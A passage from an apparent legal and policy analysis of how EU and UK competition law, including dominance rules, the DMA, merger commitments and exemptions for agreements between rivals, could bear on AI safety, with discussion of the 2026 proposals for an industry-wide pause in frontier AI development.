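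The Commission's only earlier interim order under the current rules was against the chip maker Broadcom, in 2019. Chan (2026) reported in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* that Meta called the new order "regulatory overreach" and said it would appeal. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. Ribera (2026), the EU's competition chief, hoped to decide the case before then.

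Meta also argued that technical pressures justified keeping the rivals out. The Commission rejected this, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. A company that wants to exclude an AI assistant on safety grounds will therefore need detailed evidence.

The order came less than eight months after Meta's policy. Interim measures under competition law protect only competition, so the Commission could not use them to delay the release of a model that put the public at risk unless the release also threatened to do lasting damage to the market.

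### Google's content and the Digital Markets Act

In December 2025 the Commission also opened a formal dominance case into whether Google uses publishers' articles for AI Overviews and AI Mode without fair payment or a real chance to refuse, and whether it trains its models on YouTube videos while barring rival developers from doing the same. Similar complaints led to the CMA's publisher requirement. The CMA imposed that rule after designating Google, whereas the Commission has to prove an abuse, and EU law sets no deadline for this.

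Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the Commission does not need to prove an abuse. The Act lists duties for "gatekeepers", very large companies that run "core platform services" such as search engines, operating systems and social networks. AI models are not on the list of core platform services, but Kowalski and colleagues describe two ways the Act can still apply to AI. An AI company may itself offer a core platform service and meet the gatekeeper test, or a gatekeeper may build AI into a service that the Commission has already designated, in which case the duties apply to the AI features too.

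The Commission has begun to use the Digital Markets Act in ways that affect AI companies. In November 2025 it opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers. Much of the AI industry gets its computing power and reaches its customers through those services. In January 2026 the Commission opened two proceedings to specify what Google must do. One concerns rival AI services' access to the Android phone features that Gemini uses, and the other concerns Google's duty to share search data, including whether chatbot providers qualify to receive it.

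None of the duties in the Digital Markets Act addresses the dangers of an AI model. A gatekeeper must comply with cybersecurity and product safety law when it carries out these duties, and it may take strictly necessary and proportionate steps to protect its systems when it opens them to others. These provisions only keep the Act from forcing a gatekeeper to do something unsafe.

### Data protection in a competition case

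The best precedent for bringing safety into competition law is a case about privacy. In February 2019 the Bundeskartellamt ordered Facebook to stop combining data from Instagram, WhatsApp and other companies' websites with users' Facebook accounts unless the users freely agreed. It considered the practice an abuse of dominance, partly because Facebook's terms broke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Facebook objected that only data protection authorities could decide whether it had broken the GDPR.

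In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), decided on 4 July 2023, the Court of Justice held that a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR if it needs the finding to establish an abuse of dominance. The Court said that whether a company complies with the GDPR can be a "vital clue" to whether it is competing by normal methods. It reasoned that access to personal data had become an important part of competition in the digital economy, so competition authorities could not ignore data protection rules.

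The Court also required the competition authority to check whether the data protection authorities or the courts have already ruled on the same or similar conduct. It may not contradict such a ruling, but it can draw its own conclusions under competition law. If it has doubts, or another authority is investigating, it must consult that authority and may have to wait. It can go ahead if the other authority has no objection or does not reply within a reasonable time.

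### The same argument for the AI Act

Suppose a developer with most of the EU's chatbot users releases a powerful model without the testing that the AI Act requires, and gets it to market three months before rivals that did their tests. An authority could argue as follows:

1. The developer is dominant in the supply of chatbots to consumers in the EU.
2. It has broken the AI Act by releasing the model untested.
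3. A breach of a law that binds all the leading developers is evidence that the company did not win its customers by normal competition. The Court accepted a breach of the GDPR as evidence of this kind.
4. The breach harmed competition or customers. Rivals that obeyed the law lost business because they were late, or users who could not easily leave had to accept a worse product.
5. The authority needs to establish the breach to explain the abuse, and has consulted the body responsible for the AI Act.
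6. The authority may therefore find an abuse and order the developer to end it.

The argument is reasonable in principle. The Court did not say that privacy law was the only outside law that could matter. Its reasoning was about rules on something important to competition, and the speed at which a developer can release a model is important to competition in AI. The AI Act also provides for some contact between the two fields, since Article 74 requires the national authorities that supervise AI systems to report every year anything they find that may interest competition authorities.

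Each premise is harder to establish for a real developer. Most developers covered by the AI Act's systemic-risk rules are not dominant in any market, and one with a 5% share could not commit an abuse of dominance, however reckless it was. EU courts treat a lasting share above 50% as strong evidence of dominance, and ChatGPT had more than half of UK chatbot visits in early 2024. But the General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, accepted in 2013 that large shares can be weak evidence in a young market with short innovation cycles.

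The breach must also affect competition, since the courts have long distinguished between abusing a dominant position and breaking some other law. Facebook's breach concerned the terms it imposed on its users, and gave it the data its advertising business relied on. Skipping a test to release a model early might give a developer a comparable advantage. Poor security for model weights is a weaker case, because a theft would hurt the developer and the public but not the developer's rivals. An authority could more easily argue that hiding an incident misled customers who might otherwise have left.

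The duty to consult would severely limit national authorities. The AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models, so the Bundeskartellamt would have to ask the Commission's AI Office before concluding that a developer had broken them. If the AI Office had found the testing adequate, the argument would fail at the second premise. If it was still investigating, the Bundeskartellamt might have to wait. When the Commission brings the competition case itself, its competition department and the AI Office are parts of the same institution, and a court would probably ask why both needed to act.

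The developer could also complain about being punished twice. In *bpost* (2022), a case about the Belgian postal operator, the Court allowed separate proceedings for the same conduct under sector rules and competition law, provided that the two laws pursue different aims, the authorities coordinate, and the total penalty is proportionate. If the real aim of a competition case were safety, the Commission would struggle to show that its aim differed from that of the safety rules.

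Even a successful competition case based on an AI Act breach might add little. Regulation 1/2003, which governs how the Commission enforces Articles 101 and 102, allows it to impose remedies that are proportionate and necessary to end the infringement. For an AI Act breach, the natural remedy is an order to comply with the AI Act. The case would raise the maximum fine from 3% of worldwide turnover to 10%, but it would not give the developer a new duty.

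A dominance case would also be slow. Germany's Bundeskartellamt began investigating Facebook in March 2016 and closed the case in October 2024, after Meta had given users more control over how it combined their data. OpenAI was in its first year when that investigation began, and ChatGPT had been available for almost two years when it ended.

### Commitments under Regulation 1/2003

A company under investigation can offer commitments that go beyond what the Commission could order. Under Article 9 of Regulation 1/2003, the Commission may make these commitments binding if they meet the concerns in its preliminary assessment. It publishes a summary for others to comment on, then closes the case without deciding whether the company broke the law. If the company later breaks a commitment, the Commission can reopen the case or fine it up to 10% of turnover without proving an abuse. In 2013 the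 Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for failing to show millions of Windows users the choice of browsers the company had promised.

In *Alrosa* (2010), the Court of Justice gave the Commission considerable freedom to accept commitments that companies offer during an investigation. The Commission need only check that the commitments address its concerns and that the company has not offered less burdensome ones that would address them equally well. It does not have to compare them with the remedy it could have imposed after proving an infringement. A developer facing a long investigation might therefore offer independent testing that no competition authority could have ordered.

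The testing would still have to address a competition concern. If the Commission suspected a dominant developer of misleading business customers about its model's reliability to keep them from switching, outside tests with published results could address that concern. A promise to halt development at a set danger level would not, and it would restrict the supply of new products. A commitment obtained for a purpose other than protecting competition would risk annulment for "misuse of powers", the EU's closest equivalent to the rule in *Padfield*. The developer that offered the commitment would have little reason to sue, but a competitor or business partner might sue.

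A company's partners can challenge the commitments it makes to the Commission. In 2020 the Court of Justice annulled a Commission decision that had made commitments by the film studio Paramount binding, because they interfered with the contractual rights of the French broadcaster Canal+. If an AI developer promised to delay its models for outside testing, a cloud company with a contract to receive them on the day they were ready could make a similar objection.

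Commitments can nevertheless apply to AI practices that nobody had in mind when they were made. In 2022 the French competition authority made Google's commitments on negotiating with news publishers binding. In March 2024 it fined Google €250 million for breaking several of them, partly because Google had used publishers' content for its chatbot, then called Bard, without telling the publishers. The chatbot launched after the commitments were made. The case supports writing safety commitments in general terms, but the French commitments applied to the chatbot because they already covered the use of news content.

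The Commission can also accept commitments in merger cases. When Google bought the fitness tracker company Fitbit, it promised that for ten years it would not use Europeans' health data from the devices for advertising. The Commission's aim was to protect Google's rivals in advertising, and it left privacy to the data protection authorities, but users still gained some privacy. A remedy on model weights could similarly improve safety as a side effect if it addressed a genuine loss of competition.

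### Article 21(4) and member states' interests

When a deal is large enough for the Commission to review, member states may not apply their own competition law to it, but Article 21(4) of the Merger Regulation lets them take appropriate measures to protect other legitimate interests. The Regulation names public security, media plurality and prudential rules, which keep financial institutions sound. A state that wants to rely on any other interest must first tell the Commission, which has 25 working days to decide whether to recognise it.

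AI safety is not one of the named interests. Public security would probably cover the theft of model weights by a hostile state, and perhaps a model that could help make weapons. A member state would need the Commission's approval to rely on a wider interest in AI safety. France would need that approval, for example, if it wanted to make a foreign takeover of Mistral conditional on independent testing of new models before the buyer sold them.

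The Commission reviews member states' claims that national security justifies intervening in a merger. In 2025 Italy cited national security when it attached conditions, including some on lending, to the bank UniCredit's bid for its rival Banco BPM. The Commission took the preliminary view that Italy might have broken Article 21 of the EU Merger Regulation, and UniCredit withdrew the bid. The case shows that a state can have considerable leverage over a deal even when its legal grounds are doubtful. A national condition on AI would also have to be proportionate and compatible with the rest of EU law, including the AI Act, which sets common rules so that member states do not each write their own.

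According to The Brussels Times' *EU drafts stricter merger rules to tackle 'killer acquisitions' and market power*, the draft merger guidelines include new advice on when member states may intervene to protect legitimate public interests. The advice should clarify the limits of that power, but states will still be able to use it only when there is a takeover. The draft gives the Commission no new ground for imposing conditions.

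### Why the Commission would not need this route

The AI Act gives the Commission almost everything that these arguments try to get from competition law. Its AI Office can investigate a model and order changes without showing that the developer is dominant or that anyone lost a customer. Under Article 93, if the Commission is considering measures against a model with systemic risk, the developer can offer steps to reduce the danger, and the Commission can make them binding. The Article appears to let a developer offer to halt at a set danger level, which is the only example commitment that the Act does not come close to requiring. A developer might do so to avoid losing access to the EU market.

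Kowalski and colleagues drew the same division of labour before the AI Office had any of these powers. They listed AI safety among the "policy aspects different from competition" and discussed it only for its possible effect on how markets develop.

Competition law has a higher maximum fine than the AI Act and, as the WhatsApp case showed, lets the Commission act before an investigation ends. But the Commission's competition department and its AI Office cannot simply pool their evidence. Under Article 28 of Regulation 1/2003, the Commission may use information from a competition investigation only for the purpose for which it collected it, so the AI Office could not use a dominance case to obtain documents about safety.

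Article 102 could be most useful where the pressure on safety comes from someone other than the developer, because the AI Act's duties for models fall on their provider. For example, a dominant cloud company might require a developer to deliver every new model exclusively to it by a fixed date, leaving little time for tests. If the contract shut out rival clouds, the Commission could strike down the exclusivity and the deadline that supported it. The developer would then have more time to test, even though the Commission had acted only to protect the rival clouds.

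## Permission for rivals to agree on safety

An authority can use merger control, conduct requirements and the rules on dominance to forbid a company to do something. Under the law on agreements between rivals, it can also tell companies which agreements it will leave alone. This is most useful for a promise to halt at a set danger level, which fits badly with the other powers. A developer that stops alone loses business to rivals that carry on, so it has good reason to stop only if they do too. But competition authorities usually punish rivals that agree to hold back their products.

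### What Article 101 and Chapter I forbid

Article 101 of the EU treaty forbids agreements between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition and that may affect trade between member states. Chapter I of the UK Competition Act 1998 does the same for trade within the UK. Companies can break either rule without a written contract, because both cover a "concerted practice", in which rivals knowingly coordinate instead of competing. An authority can fine each participant up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, courts will not enforce the agreement, and customers who lost money can sue.

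Article 101's examples of anticompetitive agreements include those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A pact to delay training, cap the ability of new models or keep a finished model off the market would closely fit that description.

Good intentions do not exempt such a pact from the ban. Irish beef processors had far more capacity than they needed, so they agreed that some would leave the industry and the rest would compensate them. The Court of Justice held in 2008 that the plan restricted competition by its object, even though it was meant to rescue the industry from a crisis. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned their exhaust. All three could have done better than the law required, and they assured each other that none would. Daimler escaped a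 fine by reporting the cartel. The case matters for joint safety standards as well as pauses, because rivals can use a common minimum to avoid competing to exceed it.

Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & antitrust*, applied EU competition law to fourteen forms of cooperation between AI developers and concluded that several could infringe Article 101. The proposals ranged from sharing "windfall" profits to helping a rival instead of racing it. OpenAI promised the latter in its 2018 charter, saying it would stop competing with a careful project with similar values, and start assisting it, if that project came close to building AGI first. Keeping that promise would remove a leading competitor from the market by agreement.

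Most safety cooperation is much less risky. The EU and the UK both automatically exempt many joint research agreements between competitors whose combined market share is no more than 25%. Larger companies have to assess their own agreements, but publishing safety research for everyone to use seldom harms competition. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the Commission also explains that a common technical standard normally raises no problem if anyone can help write it, the process is transparent, nobody has to adopt it, and everyone can use it on fair terms. The four example commitments would probably fare as follows:

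| What rivals agree on | Likely position | What could make it unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | Usually lawful as a common standard | A rule that nobody releases a model until every member has finished testing |
| Incident reporting | Usually lawful | Reports that reveal unreleased products or launch dates |
| Security of model weights | Usually lawful | A standard that small developers cannot afford, used to cut them off from chips or customers |
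| Halt at a set danger level | Probably restricts competition, so needs an exemption | Failing any of the exemption conditions |

### The pacing proposals of 2026

The legal question became urgent on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its own employees, which Anthropic promised to do whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

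In his essay, Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination between companies was "legally challenging" and needed government support. He asked the US government to mediate the talks or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all responded favourably the same day. Altman promised to match Anthropic on evaluators and said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before beginning.

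Within a week, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini had sued the companies in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. They accept that each company may slow down on its own and that all of them may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption, but they object to rivals deciding the matter among themselves. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements, including the remarks about a waiver.

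In Europe, the same statements could be used as evidence against the companies. Under the Commission's guidelines, public announcements can amount to a concerted practice if rivals use them to reach a common understanding, for instance by answering one another in public. In 2016, after the Commission raised a concern of this kind, container shipping companies gave it commitments to change how they announced price increases. The September exchange was much vaguer than a price announcement. Nobody named a date, a limit on computing power or a model to hold back, and the one clear promise, on evaluators, was about openness to inspection. A case based on these statements alone would probably be weak, but it would be stronger if the companies then delayed their models by similar amounts.

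### American law on an agreed pause

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) is the fullest analysis of a pause, but it concerns American law. It starts from a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models once notified. They resume when the model meets set safety thresholds.

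The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. If each company decides for itself to pause under public pressure, there is no agreement to challenge. A contract to pause looks like a promise to restrict output, which US courts ordinarily condemn without hearing any justification. Felstead considers it easier to defend a version in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor. Even then, one company's failed test would hold back another's product. The features that would make a pause work, such as verification and penalties for cheating, also help to prove that a restrictive agreement exists.

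American courts might reject the safety argument even if they agreed to hear it. In a 1978 case, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the antitrust statute.

European law is more accommodating in this respect. Companies can claim an exemption for any agreement, even one whose object is to restrict competition, though they seldom succeed with the worst kinds.

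### The four conditions for an exemption

Article 101(3) and section 9 of the Competition Act contain nearly the same test. The companies must prove all four of the following:

- The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction is indispensable to achieving it.
- The agreement does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

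Suppose the four largest Western developers agree to stop training any model that shows a defined ability to help with biological weapons, until an independent evaluator confirms that adequate safeguards exist.

To prove a benefit, the developers need concrete evidence that the pause would make the public safer. Avoided harm can count as a benefit. In 1999 the Commission exempted an agreement by washing machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because it would reduce pollution from power stations. The effect on electricity use was fairly easy to estimate, but nobody can measure how much a pause would reduce the chance of an attack. Amodei argues that researchers could use an extra year or two to make models much safer, because current models are capable enough to be worth studying. The developers would also have to answer Anthropic's own warning, which Felstead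 quotes, that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

The need for a collective pause is easier to show. Anthropic has argued that a developer pausing alone would only change who was in the lead. Both the CMA and the Commission accept in their guidance on environmental agreements that companies may need to act together when the first to act would lose out. Each term of the agreement would still have to be necessary. The companies could not agree on prices or agree to stop selling existing models, and they should send their training plans to the evaluator rather than to one another. The argument may be weaker in the EU than in Britain, because the Commission can use the AI Act to order a developer to reduce a serious risk. Companies will struggle to show that they need a pact to achieve what a regulator can already require.

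The hardest condition to meet may be the one on remaining competition. A pause works best if every leading developer joins, but then none would be left to compete on the most advanced abilities. The washing machine makers had more than 90% of European sales and still received their exemption, because they went on competing on price, design and other features. AI developers could likewise compete on price, reliability and ease of use. They would have a reasonable case for a pause limited to one dangerous ability and a few months. But an open-ended limit on the rate of progress would restrict what developers compete on most, with no obvious point at which that competition would resume.

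### Benefits to society at large

In the exemption test, "consumers" means the customers affected by the agreement. The Commission accepts that they can share in "collective benefits", such as cleaner air, but it requires that the people who benefit overlap substantially with the customers who bear the cost, and that those customers' own share of the benefit is enough to compensate them. In 2015 the Dutch competition authority rejected a plan by supermarkets, poultry farmers and processors to sell only chicken raised to higher welfare standards, because it found that shoppers valued the improvement at less than it would cost them.

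Catastrophic risks fit this rule better than many environmental ones. For example, customers who wait for a better model would get about the same protection from a man-made epidemic as people who have never used AI.

A cost-benefit calculation does not clearly count against a pause either. Suppose that six months without a new model costs a subscriber £10 a month in lost improvements, or £60 in total. British officials value preventing one death at roughly £2 million, so the subscriber breaks even if the pause lowers their own risk of death by 3 in 100,000. Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at several percent would expect a good pause to lower it by far more than that. But an authority would want evidence for that estimate, and there is no accepted way to produce it. The authority would also have to count lives lost through delay. If Amodei is right that AI could cure most major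 diseases within five to ten years, patients might die waiting for those cures.

### The Green Agreements Guidance

In October 2023 the CMA told companies how to cooperate on environmental goals without fear of a fine. The CMA wanted to ensure that competition law "does not impede legitimate collaboration" on sustainability, according to Sidley's *UK Competition and Markets Authority Publishes Green Agreements Guidance* (2023). The CMA's *Guidance on environmental sustainability agreements* (2023) covers agreements between companies at the same level of the supply chain, such as rival manufacturers, and explains the law through worked examples.

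The CMA does not expect to take enforcement action against agreements that follow the guidance. Under its open-door policy, a business, trade association or campaign group can also ask for an informal view before signing. If the CMA raises no concerns, or the companies deal with any it raises, it will not fine them if the agreement later turns out to be unlawful. The CMA had issued its first informal guidance by January 2024, according to Freeths' *Green Agreements* (2023). The request came from the Fairtrade Foundation, which wanted supermarkets to make longer-term commitments to buy goods such as bananas and coffee.

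Slaughter and May's *CMA publishes its sustainability guidance* describes the CMA's approach as generally in line with the Commission's. The CMA went further on agreements that help to combat climate change, for which companies may count the benefits to everyone in the UK, not only to their own customers. It justified this exception by the scale of the threat, public concern about it and the UK's binding commitments to cut emissions. Supporters of a similar exception for AI safety could also cite the scale of the threat and public concern, but could not point to a comparable legal target.

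The CMA's guidance on green agreements may have had less effect than its novelty suggests. A leading competition lawyer told the trade magazine Travel Weekly that it "may not make much difference" (Taylor, *CMA Guidance on Green Agreements only goes so far*).

### What guidance on AI safety would need

The CMA could probably publish similar guidance on safety agreements without new legislation, since it would only be explaining how it intended to use its existing powers. A few worked examples might be enough for research, testing standards and incident reports. The main benefit would be to reassure company lawyers. Anthropic has said that clearer rules would help determine whether and how laboratories can work together on safety standards, according to Felstead's earlier article in Lawfare. American companies are also failing to cooperate against rivals that copy their models' abilities,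 according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. However, Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing American law gives companies more room than the argument over a waiver suggests.

Guidance on a pause would be much harder to write. Companies planning a green agreement can measure tonnes of carbon and rely on a scientific consensus and a target set by Parliament. For a pause, the CMA would need a definition of the dangerous ability, a way to detect it, and an estimate of the harm avoided. The AI Security Institute could advise on the first two. A binding international agreement could supply the missing target, for instance if Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact became a treaty with specific duties.

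Parliament has already given ministers stronger powers. On the CMA's recommendation, they can exempt a category of agreements that meet the four conditions, and can attach their own conditions to the exemption. They can also exclude agreements from Chapter I for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". They did this in March 2020 so that supermarkets could coordinate food supplies during the pandemic. Companies had to notify the government of their agreements, and the government published a register of them.

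The Commission has fewer ways to give certainty. Until 2004 companies could notify it of an agreement and ask for an individual exemption. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Europe therefore has no equivalent of the waiver Amodei wants, and that the Commission's closest safe harbour covers sustainability standards. The Commission can still give informal guidance on new questions, as it did in July 2025 for port operators that wanted to buy electric machinery together. It can also declare on its own initiative that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, but it did not use this power in the first two decades after gaining it.

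### Conditions that an authority could attach

Companies that want legal protection have a reason to accept conditions. An authority could reasonably ask for independent verification, open membership, an end date, and minutes of every meeting. It could forbid members to discuss prices, customers or launch plans, and let each adopt stricter safeguards than the agreement requires. That last condition would guard against a repeat of the car makers' cartel.

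An authority can more easily justify asking for outside testing when it considers an exemption than when it reviews a merger, where such a demand would usually be unlawful because it falls outside the purpose of the power. To grant an exemption, the authority has to decide whether the claimed benefit is real. If the benefit is safety, it has a proper reason to ask who tested the models and what they found. Independent verification helps to prove the benefit, and open membership helps to show that the companies are not shutting out competitors. A careful competition official would therefore want most of the terms that safety advocates would want.

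This leverage exists only while companies want to cooperate and fear doing so without permission. Altman's statement that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption suggests that this fear is not always strong. It is probably strongest for a binding pause, the agreement most likely to bring fines and lawsuits. The CMA therefore has the most bargaining power over a pause, even though it could never order one.

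### The limits of permission

A competition authority can decline to act against a safety agreement, but it cannot make companies join one. If one leading developer refuses to join a pause, the others may decide that pausing is pointless. Companies that do join can also leave. However, an exempt agreement is enforceable in court like any other contract, so the companies could agree on damages for breaking it.

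Companies must also judge for themselves whether their agreements are legal, and they may be wrong. The CMA's informal view does not bind the courts, so customers could still sue for damages. In the UK, one claimant can bring a collective action on behalf of millions of people who have not signed up to it.

Permission in one country does not protect companies in another. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), American exporters argued that a US statute exempted their association from antitrust law. The Court of Justice held that the EU could still apply its own rules because the statute allowed the exporters to cooperate but did not require them to. The EU could give the same answer to an American waiver for Anthropic and OpenAI. British permission alone would protect the companies even less, since their largest legal risks are in the United States, where successful claimants can recover three times their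 losses.

Government encouragement does not protect companies from liability either. In late September technology executives, including those of Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a pledge at the White House to keep their AI under control. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) notes that the pledge has no legal force. Under European law, companies escape liability if a statute compels their conduct, but not if officials merely approve it. Felstead therefore regards legislation as the cleanest solution, because a company that stops when the law requires it is not colluding.

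### Protection for the companies already ahead

Many officials suspect that the developers want protection from competition. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gave his personal opinion that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", as Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The companies took their request to Congress and federal regulators, and the Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

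Other enforcers have been more cautious. In June, Felstead noted that the FTC and the US Department of Justice had opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and that several submissions had asked for protection for work on AI safety. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that in September a senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about the proposed collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. It also reports that Europe's top antitrust enforcer saw a need to regulate AI companies but thought competition between them reduced the danger.

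Critics outside government have made similar points. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse" and propose another structure for safety talks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Karpf also observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it.

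Whether a safety agreement would protect the leading company depends on its design. If every company agreed to improve its models by no more than a fixed amount each year, their ranking would hardly change, and the leader would keep its customers with less effort. If companies had to stop only when their models reached a set level of danger, the leader would reach that level first, and its rivals could narrow the gap while it waited. This second kind of agreement would help the leader only if it also made entry more expensive, for example by requiring tests that a small developer could not afford.

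In November, Amodei put more emphasis on legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and speed limits on the use of AI to improve itself. A statute would bind companies that refused to join a pact, but it would not answer Ferguson's objections, which are to the regulation as well as the exemption.

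## Pressure without a formal decision

Only companies that want to cooperate with their rivals need an authority's permission, but an authority can also change the behaviour of companies that don't need it. It often does this without a ruling, because an investigation is expensive even for a company that expects to win.

### Delay, documents, publicity and the threat of designation

Delay puts the most pressure on companies that are merging. Loan offers expire, staff leave and customers put off purchases while the buyer waits. If the companies have already completed the deal, the CMA can order them to run the businesses separately until its review ends. Delay puts much less pressure on a partnership that is already running. Microsoft and OpenAI kept working together throughout the CMA's inquiry, and OpenAI raised new money during it.

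A company that receives a demand for documents has to pay lawyers and use managers' time to answer it. Since January 2025 the CMA has also been able to fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide turnover for failing to answer. The demands can cover a very large number of documents. The CMA's decision on Microsoft and OpenAI cites Microsoft documents with serial numbers above 600,000. The documents can also raise doubts about what a company has told the CMA. Both companies gave the CMA an early account of certain consent rights in their contracts, and the CMA then found "numerous instances" in their internal documents that apparently did not fit that account. The published decision leaves out the details.

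An authority that announces an inquiry into a company alerts the company's customers, investors and rivals, as well as authorities abroad. It can also use publicity without opening an inquiry. On the day Meta launched Muse, the CMA published its expectations and, with other regulators, invited users to report their experiences of AI agents on an online form. The form costs little to run, and Meta knows that complaints will reach officials who have promised to act on any concerns.

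The CMA can threaten designation before it has opened a case. Designation lasts five years, so a company may change its contracts to keep the CMA from opening one.

### When a company gives way

In a simple model, a company gives way when the expected cost of continued scrutiny exceeds the cost of the concession. The expected cost has two parts:

expected cost of scrutiny = (monthly cost × months remaining) + (chance of an adverse decision × cost of that decision)

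Suppose a cloud company faces a nine-month investigation that costs it £3 million a month. It sees a 40% chance of designation, and expects the resulting rules to cost £200 million. Its expected cost is £27 million for the investigation plus £80 million for the possible rules, or £107 million in total. The table compares this company with a developer waiting for an authority to clear a large investment. All the figures are invented.

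| Company and concession | Cost of the investigation | Expected cost of an adverse decision | Total cost of scrutiny | Cost of the concession | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company drops its exit fees | £27m | £80m | £107m | £30m | Gives way |
| Cloud company ends a profitable licensing practice | £27m | £80m | £107m | £400m | Refuses |
| Developer accepts six weeks of outside testing | £600m (six months at £100m) | £600m (20% of £3bn) | £1.2bn | £150m | Gives way |
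| Developer promises to halt at a set danger level | £600m | £600m | £1.2bn | £5bn (10% chance of losing £50bn) | Refuses |

The cloud company would refuse to change its licensing even if it were certain of designation, because designation would cost it £227 million and the change would cost £400 million. Designation would cost less because its rules would take effect later than a voluntary commitment and might be milder. An authority can therefore expect to win cheap concessions with a threat, but it must usually make a formal order to get expensive ones.

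The model assumes that the concession ends the scrutiny. If dropping the exit fees only halved the chance of designation, the company would save £40 million by spending £30 million, and might not bother. A concession can also cost more than it first appears, because other countries may ask for the same. In March 2026 Microsoft said in *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* that it would tell regulators around the world about the changes it was making for the CMA. But if a company has already made a change elsewhere, repeating it in Britain costs little.

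### Microsoft and Activision

On 26 April 2023 the CMA blocked Microsoft's $69.7 billion purchase of Activision Blizzard, the publisher of Call of Duty. It feared that Microsoft would keep Activision's games for its own cloud gaming service, which streams games from remote computers. Microsoft had offered to license the games to certain rivals for ten years. According to Macfarlanes' *GAME OVER?* (2023), the CMA rejected the offer because it would be hard to monitor and easy to get round, and did not cover every business model or future competitor.

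Microsoft appealed, and its president, Brad Smith, publicly called the decision "the darkest day in our four decades in Britain". In May the European Commission accepted a ten-year licensing promise much like the one the CMA had refused. On 11 July an American judge declined to stop the deal, which left the CMA as the only major authority still blocking it. The same day, the CMA and Microsoft asked the Competition Appeal Tribunal to pause the appeal so that they could talk.

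In August Microsoft proposed a different deal, in which it would sell the French games company Ubisoft the right to stream Activision's existing games, and those released over the next 15 years, outside the European Economic Area. The CMA treated this as a new merger and cleared it on 13 October. The CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, complained that Microsoft's tactics were no way to engage with the authority.

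Microsoft's concession fits the model. It gave up rights in a small and uncertain market to save a very large purchase, and it would have owed Activision at least $3 billion if the deal had collapsed. But the model leaves out the pressure on the CMA. By July it faced a court case, hostile publicity and isolation abroad, and it agreed to reconsider a takeover it had said it had to prohibit. The CMA still got more than Microsoft had offered in the spring, because Ubisoft now owned the rights and did not depend on Microsoft to honour a licence.

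The CMA could get this only because it had already blocked the deal. None of its AI partnership cases even reached an in-depth investigation, so developers and their investors have had less reason to fear a block.

### The app store commitments

In February 2026 the CMA proposed to accept voluntary commitments from Apple and Google instead of writing its first rules for their mobile platforms. Both companies offered to review and rank apps fairly, objectively and transparently. They also offered to stop using data from other developers' apps to build their own products, though both denied doing so. Apple also offered to publish criteria for deciding which iPhone functions other developers could use.

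The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 provides for commitments only when the CMA is investigating a breach of a conduct requirement or considering a pro-competition intervention. Macfarlanes' *The CMA's SMS investigations into Apple and Google* concludes that Apple's and Google's commitments have no basis in statute and that the CMA cannot fine a company for breaking them. The companies will publish figures on their compliance and report to the CMA in confidence. If they fail to comply, the CMA could impose formal requirements, as Kennedys' *The UK digital markets regime in action* (2026) notes, but it would have to start that process from the beginning.

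Apple and Google had good reason to agree to the commitments. The CMA had already designated them, so it could realistically have imposed formal rules, and the commitments largely matched policies they already had. Macfarlanes calls the result a "quick win" that involves few real changes to what the companies do.

### The cloud commitments

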